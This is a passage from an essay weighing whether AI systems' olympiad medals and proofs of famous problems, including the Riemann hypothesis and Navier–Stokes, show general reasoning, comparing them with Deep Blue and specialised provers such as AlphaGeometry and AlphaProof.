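If Wood is right, human experts could have found the proof, but that does not make the model narrow. Patience and wide knowledge are useful in almost every field, and a person who used them to solve the problem would get full credit for reasoning. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that another general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, arrived at the same central construction in 15 rounds without internet access. Unlike OpenAI's model, though, it had help from a system that ran many agents and carried partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next.

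### Did the 2025 medals show a new ability?

Olympiad medals are a less direct test, because the cutoff for gold depends on how human contestants score, and people and models often find different problems difficult. Epoch AI made this point before the 2025 contest. It wanted to see creative problem-solving, and gave a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, usually the hardest.

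Both companies' models then solved problem 3. But Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that this was not the breakthrough it had been looking for, because the problem was unusually easy for its place in the contest. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated the difficulty of the five problems the models solved at 5 to 25, and the one they missed at 50, which he calls "brutal". Google had already announced in May that Deep Think could solve a problem rated 30. The contest therefore had no problems in the range where a new ability would have shown up.

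Epoch AI also looked at the solutions. Problem 3 can be solved with the obvious approach of substituting different numbers, especially primes, into the stated condition. The models did that, as people do. Problem 1 concerns lines covering a triangle of points. A person can see that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, and Chen's solution covers this step in one sentence. The models needed paragraphs of algebra for it, and Epoch AI suspected that they lacked the spatial intuition to see this directly.

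The models' reliability did impress Epoch AI. Each model could submit only one answer per problem, and each wrote five proofs without a gap, even though no software could check them. An ability to meet standards that only human experts can apply would be valuable well beyond mathematics. This supports part of OpenAI's case, but it is a smaller claim than saying the models had begun to reason in a new way.

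Epoch AI's argument was sound for 2025, when the models failed to solve a hard problem, but it depended on that failure. In 2026, models with perfect scores solved problems 3 and 6, on each of which the median human contestant scored zero. The scores alone do not show whether the solutions were creative. The unit distance proof is better evidence of creativity, since several mathematicians examined the model's reasoning and one called its key idea ingenious.

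### A bet on the Olympiad

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had said years earlier how much a gold medal would change their minds. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano set out the terms of their bet on whether an AI would win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano gave a separate 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which under his rules usually meant problem 6.

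Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit if an AI won, because his probability of 16% was twice Christiano's 8%, and one bit corresponds to a factor of two. Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit if no AI won, since both thought that result more likely.

Christiano also said how a win would affect his other forecasts:

| Forecast | Before | After an AI gold |
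|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 | 25% | About 40% |
| A "hard takeoff", in which AI abilities leap ahead very quickly | 30% | About 50% |

The odds roughly double in both cases, going from 1:3 to 2:3 in the first. Christiano added that the changes would be somewhat smaller if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, as happened in 2025. He lost the main bet, and a later comment on the post says he confirmed this. But his 4% prediction held, because no AI solved the hardest problem until 2026, a year after the bet's deadline.

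These were changes in how soon and how suddenly Christiano expected powerful AI. He was far more reserved about what a gold medal would show about the nature of intelligence. He wrote that the bet "doesn't bear that much on deep facts about intelligence", because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. They disagreed mainly about how soon those methods would succeed.

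The bet also did not require the winning system to be general-purpose. In the comments, a former IMO silver medallist argued that a program built for the contest might score 35 points in a favourable year without coming close to solving the hardest problem. Systems got exactly this result in 2025, but they were language models. It is unclear how much that difference matters.

### Why it matters which system wins

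Under Bayes' rule, evidence should change your confidence in a hypothesis according to how much more likely that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the hypothesis is that a system has general reasoning ability, meaning that it can reason its way through unfamiliar problems in many fields. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose you start out 20% sure of this, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then the system wins gold.

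A specialised prover might have a 60% chance of winning gold if it has general ability. Without general ability, it might still have a 30% chance, because its developers can design it entirely for the contest. Winning gold would therefore double the odds that it has general ability from 1:4 to 1:2, raising the probability from 20% to 33%.

Now suppose that a general-purpose model wins gold after little training in mathematics. Without general ability it would have few ways to succeed, so its chance of gold might be only 10%. Gold is then six times as likely if the hypothesis is true. The odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

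| Winner | Chance of gold with general ability | Chance without it | Probability of general ability after gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised prover | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| General-purpose model, trained heavily on proofs | 60% | 20% | 43% |
| General-purpose model, trained little on mathematics | 60% | 10% | 60% |

Most people would start with a figure lower than 20% for the specialised prover, but using 20% throughout isolates the effect of the medal. The medal counts for more when narrow preparation is less likely to explain it. Preparation explains nearly all of Deep Blue's victory, so that victory should hardly change anyone's estimate.

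Specialised provers deserve serious consideration. In 2025 Harmonic's system, which writes formal proofs, solved the same five IMO problems as the language models. A commenter on *openai claims imo gold medal* cited the record of specialised systems to argue that much of the IMO is not a strong signal of general intelligence. The commenter also doubted that OpenAI had reached gold without training its model on proofs.

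That doubt seems justified. Wei belonged to MathGen, an OpenAI team that had set out to do well at the IMO, and Brown said that the company had collected high-quality mathematics data and trained on it. "Not task-specific" apparently described the methods more than the data. The 2025 medals probably fit the middle row of the table best, which makes them better evidence than a specialised prover's gold would be, but not by as much as OpenAI suggested in its announcement. The model behind the unit distance proof may belong closer to the bottom row, since OpenAI said it had not trained that model specifically for mathematics, though it did not say that the model had seen little mathematics.

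Wood warned that one published success does not show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. If a model had a 1% chance of solving each of 100 open problems, it would have a 63% chance of solving at least one, and announcing only that success would make it look much more capable than it was. This objection is weaker for the unit distance problem than for most of Erdős's other problems, because so many mathematicians had already tried to solve it. It would be weaker still if OpenAI published the model's results on the rest of the collection.

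## How much human expertise goes into AI provers

OpenAI said it had not trained the model behind the unit distance proof specifically for mathematics. But the proof relies on number fields that mathematicians have known how to construct since the 1960s, and the model presumably learned about them from human writing. Deep Blue's chess knowledge also came from people, but its engineers had to build in each pattern separately. A language model can learn from papers mathematicians wrote for each other.

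### AlphaGeometry's rules and its language model

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's specialised prover for plane geometry. The system combines hand-built knowledge with learning, and its developers measured how well the hand-built part performs alone.

The hand-built part is a deduction engine with rules of geometry, such as that two triangles with three matching sides also have matching angles. The engine applies these rules to the facts of a problem until they produce no new facts, and an algebra routine works out what follows from sums of angles and ratios of lengths.

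The engine cannot add points to the diagram, though many proofs need them. The researchers' simplest example is to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. Adding D, the midpoint of BC, makes this easy. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides (AB = AC, BD = CD and the shared side AD), so the angles at B and C are equal. AlphaGeometry's language model suggests points like D, and the engine runs again after each suggestion until it finds a proof or runs out of attempts.

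The model learned to do this without any human proofs. A program drew random diagrams, and the engine deduced everything it could about each one. The program then picked a conclusion and traced which points and steps it depended on. Suppose a diagram contains A, B, C and D as above, and the conclusion is that the angles at B and C are equal. Stating the theorem requires only A, B and C, but the proof also uses D, so the model learns to supply D when it sees the theorem. The researchers generated 100 million theorems with proofs this way, and about 9 million needed at least one added point.

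To test AlphaGeometry, people translated 30 problems from International Mathematical Olympiads since 2000 into the system's own notation. About a quarter of Olympiad geometry problems do not fit that notation.

| Method | Problems solved, out of 30 | Any learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction engine alone | 14 | No |
| Engine with hand-written advice on adding points | 18 | No |
| Engine with Wu's method | 21 | No |
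| AlphaGeometry | 25 | Yes |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | 27 | Yes |

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, and the average gold medallist would have solved 25.9. More than half of its solutions, 14, needed only its symbolic deduction engine. Adding hand-written advice to the engine raised the total to 18, while adding the language model instead raised it to 25.

The two rows with Wu's method come from later work by Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues. The mathematician Wu Wen-tsün developed this method in the 1970s. It turns a geometry problem into equations between coordinates and uses algebra to check whether the conclusion follows. For example, suppose A is at (−1, 0), B is at (1, 0), and P = (x, y) is another point on the circle with diameter AB, so x² + y² = 1. The claim that PA and PB meet at a right angle becomes (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0. This expands to x² + y²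 − 1 = 0, which is the equation of the circle, so the claim is true. Harder problems produce many equations, and the method eliminates their variables one at a time.

AlphaGeometry's developers had reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it, including two that AlphaGeometry had missed. When they combined it with deduction rules like AlphaGeometry's, it solved 21 on an ordinary laptop, with a limit of five minutes per problem.

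Programs with no learning therefore came within four problems of AlphaGeometry. The test had only thirty problems, but the result suggests that much of AlphaGeometry's success came from expertise that people had already turned into rules and algebra. The language model mainly replaced human skill at choosing useful constructions, which people had only partly managed to write down.

### AlphaProof

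DeepMind's AlphaProof works in Lean and covers much more of mathematics. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues explained its training in Nature in 2025, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*:

1. The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 examples of tactics in Mathlib.
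2. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produced many versions of each, about 80 million statements in all.
3. AlphaProof then trained on these statements in much the same way as AlphaZero trained on games. The network suggested tactics and estimated how promising each goal was, a tree search explored them, and Lean checked the results. The network learned from the proofs that the search found.
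4. For very hard problems, AlphaProof added a further round of training. A language model wrote a huge number of variants of the target problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof practised on those while it kept trying the original.

Mistakes in automatically translating problems into formal language do little harm in training. AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, so a mistranslated problem could still be a useful exercise. But proving the wrong statement in a contest earns no points, so people translated the 2024 Olympiad problems by hand.

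AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of the extra training. A newer version of AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

AlphaProof started with much more human knowledge than AlphaZero did, and it also depended on people for problems of suitable difficulty. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so its opponent was always as strong as it was and the games stayed challenging as it improved. A theorem prover has no opponent, so someone has to supply problems that are neither trivial nor too hard for it to solve. AlphaProof's came from a million problems that people had written, although it had to find the Lean proofs itself.

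### An open specialised prover

Outside researchers can examine the training of open provers more closely. Goedel-Prover, from a team led by researchers at Princeton, appeared in two versions in 2025. For the first, Lin, Tang and colleagues trained language models to translate problems into Lean from Numina, a large collection of school and competition mathematics. This produced 1.64 million Lean statements. They then used an existing open prover to write the first proofs, kept those that Lean accepted and trained their own model on them. They ran the improved model on the statements again and used its successful proofs as training data for the next round.

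The second version starts from Qwen3, a general-purpose model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and many of its training exercises are generated automatically. When it fails to prove a theorem, a program can extract the subgoals it was working on and turn them into easier problems. Language models also write simpler and harder variants of existing problems. Given 32 attempts per problem, the largest model proved about 88% of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a standard set of mostly competition mathematics. Letting it read Lean's error messages and correct its proofs raised this to about 90%.

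A specialised prover like this one has few hand-written mathematical rules beyond those in Lean. But most of its exercises are derived from problems that people wrote, and it starts with whatever Qwen3 had already learned from human text.

### What general-purpose models learn from

The developers of the leading general-purpose models publish little about their training data, though they clearly use a great deal of mathematical writing. A 2022 Google experiment gives an idea of how much such writing can help. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz and colleagues further trained PaLM, a general language model, on 38.5 billion tokens from scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Its score on a test of competition problems rose from 8.8% to 33.6%. They did not change the network's design or add any mathematical rules.

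Developers also pay for expertise. Companies such as Surge AI and Mercor recruit people with advanced degrees to write problems, solutions and marking schemes. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said in 2025 that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them. Noam Brown said that OpenAI had collected high-quality mathematics data before the 2025 Olympiad, but he did not say how much of it the company had bought.

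Mathlib is a third source, and models use it both in training and while they work. They can also add a great deal to it. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents built on Mathlib to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles completed the first proof in the 1990s. Anthropic reports that the Lean proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib.

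People gave the Claude agents very little mathematical help. They occasionally gave instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", which set a priority without explaining how to do the work. The agents needed little guidance partly because they were following a simplified version of Wiles's proof that three mathematicians had already published, which laid out the whole argument. Filling in the details was still hard, and in several earlier attempts the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

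### Who supplied what in the Riemann proof

Nobody had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to follow. Levent Alpöge, who announced one on 20 November 2026, is an expert in the field. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes Alpöge as a serious number theorist and a junior fellow at the Harvard Society of Fellows who now works at Anthropic. As a student, Alpöge had planned to attack the problem decades later and tried to learn every tool that might help. The Claude model that Alpöge used was an unreleased version, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

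The proof's correctness isn't in doubt. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, and then, a day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the proof and the formal statement. It is harder to establish how much of the proof was Alpöge's work and how much was Claude's.

They started from an existing proof of an easier problem. The Riemann hypothesis has a counterpart for function fields, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Mathematicians proved it in the 1940s, and in 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a simpler method. In outline, it limits the number of points on a curve by constructing a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so there can be at most 1,000 points. If the polynomial is zero ten times over at each point, as (x − 3)¹⁰ is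 at x = 3, there can be at most 100. The method needs this repetition, called multiplicity, to get a strong enough limit.

Multiplicity shows up in a polynomial's derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so Alpöge and Claude needed a substitute. In the statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says they found one in theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Each lift in a chain mimics some multiplicity. For a sum over the powers of primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

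Alpöge reports setting the direction of the work. Two quite different ideas had come up in a simplified version of the problem, and Alpöge thought of combining them and steered Claude towards a similar situation in the real one. After that, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The later steps used automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, a branch of number theory in which Alpöge admits to having little mastery.

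At least one idea came from elsewhere. The timeline that Mowshowitz summarises starts on 6 October with an argument in OpenAI's mathematics release and ends on 16 November. Alpöge, a human expert, recognised the argument as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity, saw what it might be good for, and took it to another company's model.

This account warrants some caution because Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, and Claude compiled the timeline. Few outsiders can check the story against the mathematics yet, either. One expert quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* said that the description of the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean proof made it worth taking seriously. But in Quanta's view, this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seemed to have required its human guide's expertise.

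An earlier attempt is some evidence for that view. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Anthropic described the result as extending mathematicians' ideas. Three months later, with Alpöge guiding it, Claude succeeded. The comparison does not show how much Alpöge helped, though, because OpenAI's argument had appeared in the meantime and the model may also have improved.

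### Alpöge and the grandmasters

Alpöge's role resembles Joel Benjamin's at IBM in some ways. Each was an expert employed by the company whose machine they were helping and had knowledge the machine lacked.

When Benjamin noticed that Deep Blue mishandled its rooks, Hsu had to turn the observation into a feature of the chip, which then affected every later game. Alpöge, by contrast, could discuss a half-formed idea with Claude in the language of mathematicians, without an engineer. His guidance helped with one proof, and nothing suggests that anyone built it into Claude for use on other problems.

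Benjamin also remained a better judge of chess than Deep Blue, and could often look at a suspicious move and say what was wrong with it. Alpöge, by contrast, could not fully explain the later parts of the Riemann proof when announcing it. Claude therefore can't have just carried out a plan that Alpöge had already worked out.

A closer comparison may be with a research supervisor who suggests a promising approach to a student and is then overtaken. Mathematicians would credit both. It is less clear whether prize committees will credit an AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof. Forshaw reports that its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from before AI and the institute had not decided what to do.

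Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment, a reference to the move that astonished Go experts when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. AlphaGo chose that move without human guidance during the game. The unit distance proof is a better match in that respect, because OpenAI's model produced the mathematics in one go.

### Comparing the systems

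People can put knowledge of a field into a system through its design, its training data, or help with a particular game or problem.

| System | Rules, features and settings chosen for the field | Human examples in training | Human help with a particular game or problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | About 8,000 chess patterns, most of their weights, and the rules of chess | 700,000 grandmaster games, used to choose opening moves, and some expert preferences | Opening lines prepared for Kasparov, and changes to the weights between games |
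| AlphaZero | The rules and the layout of the board | None | None |
| AlphaGeometry | Deduction rules, an algebra routine and the kinds of construction allowed | None, because the engine generated the proofs | People translated each test problem |
| AlphaProof | Lean's rules and tactics, and a search designed for proofs | Mathematical text, code, Mathlib proofs and about a million problems | People translated the Olympiad problems |
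| General-purpose model | Very little, apart from Lean when it writes formal proofs | Papers, textbooks, Mathlib, and problems and solutions bought from experts | None reported in finding the unit distance proof, but about six weeks of work with an expert on the Riemann hypothesis |

Someone who looks mainly at the first column will conclude that general-purpose models need little expertise, which is partly right. No engineer had to tell OpenAI's model which number fields to try, or write a feature for theta lifts into Claude. The same kind of network, trained in much the same way, also handles law and medicine.

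The second column suggests instead that these models absorb a great deal of expertise in every field at once, and the evidence favours this reading. PaLM's score almost quadrupled after further training on technical writing, and Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed a published argument. According to Quanta Magazine, Gowers pointed out that the unit distance proof relies on difficult mathematics that people had already worked out, although he did not think any human should get credit for the solution.

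The Riemann proof also draws on a large literature. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a 265-page guide that includes a census of the published results the proof uses. The Lean version depends directly only on Mathlib, so the new code had to supply whatever Mathlib lacked. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the proof matched the official ones exactly. Alpöge and Claude's library added 175,187 files.

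Those figures exaggerate how much new mathematics the proof needed. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. All six proof checkers that Rubinstein ran accepted the shorter version. Line and file counts are therefore a poor measure of how much a system contributed beyond what people had already written.

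Chollet's complaint that the engineers had done the thinking was largely true of Deep Blue. Benjamin's advice about rooks told the machine what to value in the positions it would face. Claude also learned from human experts, but the mathematicians whose papers it learned from had not worked out how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. They supplied tools, as they do for every student, and somebody still had to find the combination that worked. In a March interview quoted in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Terence Tao said a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a link between areas that had seemed unconnected. A system that has read widely has an advantage in finding such links, but it still has to find them.

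Still, these models were trained on far more text than any student could read. Chollet's measure of intelligence divides by experience, so this counts heavily against them. It also makes it hard to judge how original a given step is, because nobody can easily search all the training data for something similar.

The table also shows that needing little domain knowledge isn't what makes a system general. AlphaZero and AlphaGeometry learned without human examples and are narrow, while general-purpose models learned from the most human examples and are by far the broadest. Needing little domain input can still be good evidence that a training method leads to discoveries that people didn't supply.

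If a model's breadth comes from absorbing what experts have written, the model should be weaker in fields where they have written little. Mathematics is unusually well documented, since a proof has to include every step that a trained reader could not supply. The grandmasters at IBM found chess intuition much harder to write down. Experts in many practical fields also struggle to explain how they make decisions, so a model that learns mainly from text has less of their expertise to absorb.

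## Whether large-scale search counts as reasoning

Deep Blue combined its experts' chess knowledge with a search through billions of positions, and many people thought the search was reason enough not to call it intelligent. A writer in the Washington Examiner argued that computers do not reason or think when they play chess, but "simply calculate". This objection matters again because AI systems can make an enormous number of attempts to prove a theorem before one works.

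In the first game of the 1996 match, which Kasparov lost, Deep Blue gave up a pawn in a way that struck him as a sign of a new kind of intelligence. He later learned that it had calculated that it would win the pawn back six moves later, so the move was not a sacrifice in its calculations. In his Time article *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he asked whether a move is intelligent if a computer makes it for completely different reasons from his own.

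### McDermott on blind steps

Drew McDermott thought that any intelligence would look like a blind process once someone had explained how it worked. An explanation has to break intelligence down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, or it leaves intelligence unexplained. The brain presumably works this way too, because no single neuron is intelligent.

People often told McDermott that grandmasters do not examine 200 million positions a second, and he asked how they knew. Grandmasters aren't aware of doing so, but people are unaware of most of what their brains do. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mainly from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. The right one would come to mind, and spectators would call this insight. If a computer made the same comparisons, anyone could read a list of them, and the process would look like drudgery.

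This is a good reply to the word "blindly", but it only removes an objection, because mechanical steps don't always add up to intelligence. Deep Blue could get a perfect answer by looking up a position in one of its endgame databases, for example, but hardly anyone would call that reasoning. McDermott therefore still needed another standard, breadth, to judge the machine.

### Tao on cleverness

The mathematician Terence Tao made a related distinction about modern AI in a December 2025 post. He doubted that current tools could reach genuine "artificial general intelligence", but he thought that "artificial general cleverness" was becoming a reality. By this he meant the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means, such as chance, brute force or tricks traceable to the training data. He thinks cleverness and intelligence, which tend to go together in people,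 are much less connected in AI. He compared using these tools to watching a magic trick, which can lose its wonder once you know how it works.

In using the word "general", Tao grants modern AI some of the breadth that Deep Blue lacked, so his doubts are only about how it gets its answers. The comparison with magic doesn't add much to those doubts because, by McDermott's argument, any intelligence, including a person's, would be just as disappointing once someone explained it.

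Tao also wrote that clever tools have a "non-trivial success rate" and work best with strict checks that filter out bad attempts. This part of his description is more useful because researchers can measure a success rate. The checker accounts for much of the result when a model proves a theorem once in a million attempts, but very little when the model succeeds half the time.

### How selective was Deep Blue?

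*The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) contains two opposite accounts of the match. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan thought Deep Blue had won through "brute calculating ability". Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata replied that most of the machine's improvement since 1996 came from chess knowledge.

Simon and Munakata based their case on an estimate that, with alpha-beta and Deep Blue's other methods for skipping moves, each extra ply made the search only four or five times bigger. Doubling the machine's speed therefore deepened the search by half a ply at most. Yet Kasparov and the grandmasters who watched the match saw a change in the quality of Deep Blue's play, especially in how it adapted to different kinds of position. Simon and Munakata attributed this to a large store of openings, better scoring and, perhaps most important,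 the ability to value the same feature differently in different positions.

Simon and Munakata's explanation of the improvement holds up well. IBM's test, in which a slowed-down chip won all ten games without an advantage in speed, also supports it. The case for their claim that Deep Blue was increasingly selective is weaker. A chess position has about 36 legal moves, and alpha-beta can at best reduce the growth per ply to the square root of that number, 6. Most of the drop from 36 to four or five could therefore come from alpha-beta, which works in any similar two-player game, although it works best when the program guesses good moves first.

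The search that remained was still huge. Simon and Munakata thought that human players almost never examine more than 1,000 branches before choosing a move. They estimated that Deep Blue examined 18 billion positions in three minutes, a little below the 23 billion implied by its average speed in the match. Even the lower figure is 18 million times their figure for humans. Deep Blue was extremely selective compared with a program that examined all of the roughly 5 × 10¹⁸ positions at the end of a 12-ply search, but hardly selective compared with Kasparov.

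### 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem is whether a smoothly moving fluid can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI's models proved that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search in unusual detail.

OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones and a few others. They ran it as a large number of agents, copies of the model that work on their own and use tools. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages to others in their group. Over the next four days, the staff guided the effort in several ways:

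1. They gave different groups different versions of the problem. Two versions, A and B, ask for a proof that the fluid always stays smooth. C and D ask for a proof that it can blow up.
2. They also set some easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the friction inside a fluid. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours by finding a blowup with no outside force.
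3. The staff decided from this that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
4. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.
5. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They then used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed these on in new prompts.

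The successful group had received such prompts and contained about 10,000 agents. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, it had a proof of version C, which also settles D. In the proof, a smooth outside force sets a still fluid spinning. The vortex spirals inward, becoming longer, thinner and faster until its speed becomes unbounded, while its total energy stays finite. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

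AlphaZero uses a formula to choose which branches get more simulations. At OpenAI, staff made some of the equivalent decisions when they moved agents to Navier–Stokes and combined the groups' ideas. The agents therefore did not run the whole search themselves, although OpenAI does not report that the staff supplied any steps of the proof.

The search also built on earlier work. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relied heavily on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. They combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, into one solution that blows up. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The remaining step was to find a similar combination of layers whose combined force was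 smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

The rumour may also have helped by making the problem seem solvable. Willison (2026) compared this to computer security, where a rumour of a bug can now be enough for someone else to find it. The rumour turned out to concern Levent Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on related problems for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's tools. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions. OpenAI said that neither its staff nor its agents had seen the pair's unpublished work. At the time, it said it was unlikely, but not impossible, that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

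### Counting positions and counting tokens

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which sounds comparable to the 23 billion positions Deep Blue could examine for one move.

| | Deep Blue, one move | OpenAI's agents, Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 minutes | 88 hours |
| Working in parallel | 480 chips | About 10,000 agents |
| Total | About 23 billion positions | About 130 billion tokens |
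| Average per chip or agent | About 48 million positions | About 13 million tokens |
| Speed of the whole system | 126 million positions a second | About 410,000 tokens a second |

Each agent's thirteen million tokens come to roughly ten million words, or a hundred long books. These averages are rough because the staff moved agents between problems during the run. The agents also sent each other 2.7 million messages, about 270 each. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, so most of the text was probably the agents' own working.

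Each position was an alternative that Deep Blue scored and then discarded, whereas a token is a fragment of text, and most tokens just continue a line of thought already under way. If trying out one idea takes 50,000 tokens on average, which is an invented figure, the agents tried 2.6 million ideas, or one for every 9,000 or so positions that Deep Blue examined for a single move.

The agents used far more computing power than Deep Blue did, though they probably used it to examine far fewer alternatives. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to process one chess position, whereas a large language model typically needs many billions of arithmetic operations to produce one token. Calling both "brute force" is ambiguous, because the term could refer to the amount of computation or the number of alternatives examined.

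Timothy Gowers's measure of a proof's difficulty is the number of bits of hints an expert would need to find it. With 2.6 million attempts, blind guessing could cover every combination of about 21 yes-or-no hints, because 2²¹ is about 2.1 million. A thousand times as many agents would add only ten more bits. Guessing 100 bits at once would take about 10³⁰ attempts. Nobody has measured how many bits the Navier–Stokes proof needed once Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method was available, but the sheer number of attempts explains the success only if the proof needed few bits.

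A system needs far fewer attempts if it can recognise progress. Suppose the 100 bits come in ten stages of ten bits each, and the system can tell when it has got a stage right. Each stage then takes about 1,000 attempts, and the whole proof takes about 10,000. Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is correct, but not that it brings the proof closer. Someone or something has to judge that, as an evaluation function scores an unfinished chess game. At OpenAI the agents presumably made most of these judgements, with Codex and the staff making others.

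I think the "blind search" objection goes wrong here. A search is blind if it cannot distinguish promising unfinished work from unpromising, however many or few attempts it makes. Deep Blue's search wasn't blind in this sense, but people had written its evaluation function. The model learned to recognise promising ideas about fluids, to whatever extent it can, without anyone writing a function for that.

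### Three ways to search for faster matrix multiplication

AI systems have attacked matrix multiplication with an AlphaZero-style tree search, with a language model that rewrites programs, and with proofs.

The standard way of multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes 8 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes 7. The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because you can divide a large matrix into four blocks, treat the blocks as numbers, and use the same method again to multiply the blocks. Each time the matrix doubles in width, the work grows by a factor of 7 instead of 8. Multiplying two n × n matrices then takes about n^2.81 operations instead of n³, since 2^2.81 is about 7.

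Mathematicians call the lowest achievable power the exponent of matrix multiplication. It cannot be lower than 2, because the answer has n² entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts that decades of work had lowered the upper limit to about 2.371 by 2024, and that many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

AlphaTensor, DeepMind's 2022 adaptation of AlphaZero, searched for ways to multiply matrices by playing a game in which each move is one multiplication. For 4 × 4 matrices, using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

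DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) used a language model inside an evolutionary search. The model proposed changes to a computer program, an automatic test scored each new version, and the best versions became the starting point for further changes. In one application, the programs searched for ways to multiply matrices, and one of them found a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications.

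*alphaevolve matrix multiplication discovery* points out that the mathematician Waksman had got down to 46 multiplications in 1970, although some headlines called AlphaEvolve's result the first improvement in 56 years. Waksman's method assumes that a × b equals b × a, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so it doesn't work on blocks within blocks. AlphaEvolve's method doesn't need this assumption.

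In late September 2026, OpenAI's models brought the upper bound on the exponent below 2.258, and on 2 October they lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4.

| Source | Result | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen, 1969 | 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications | 2.81 |
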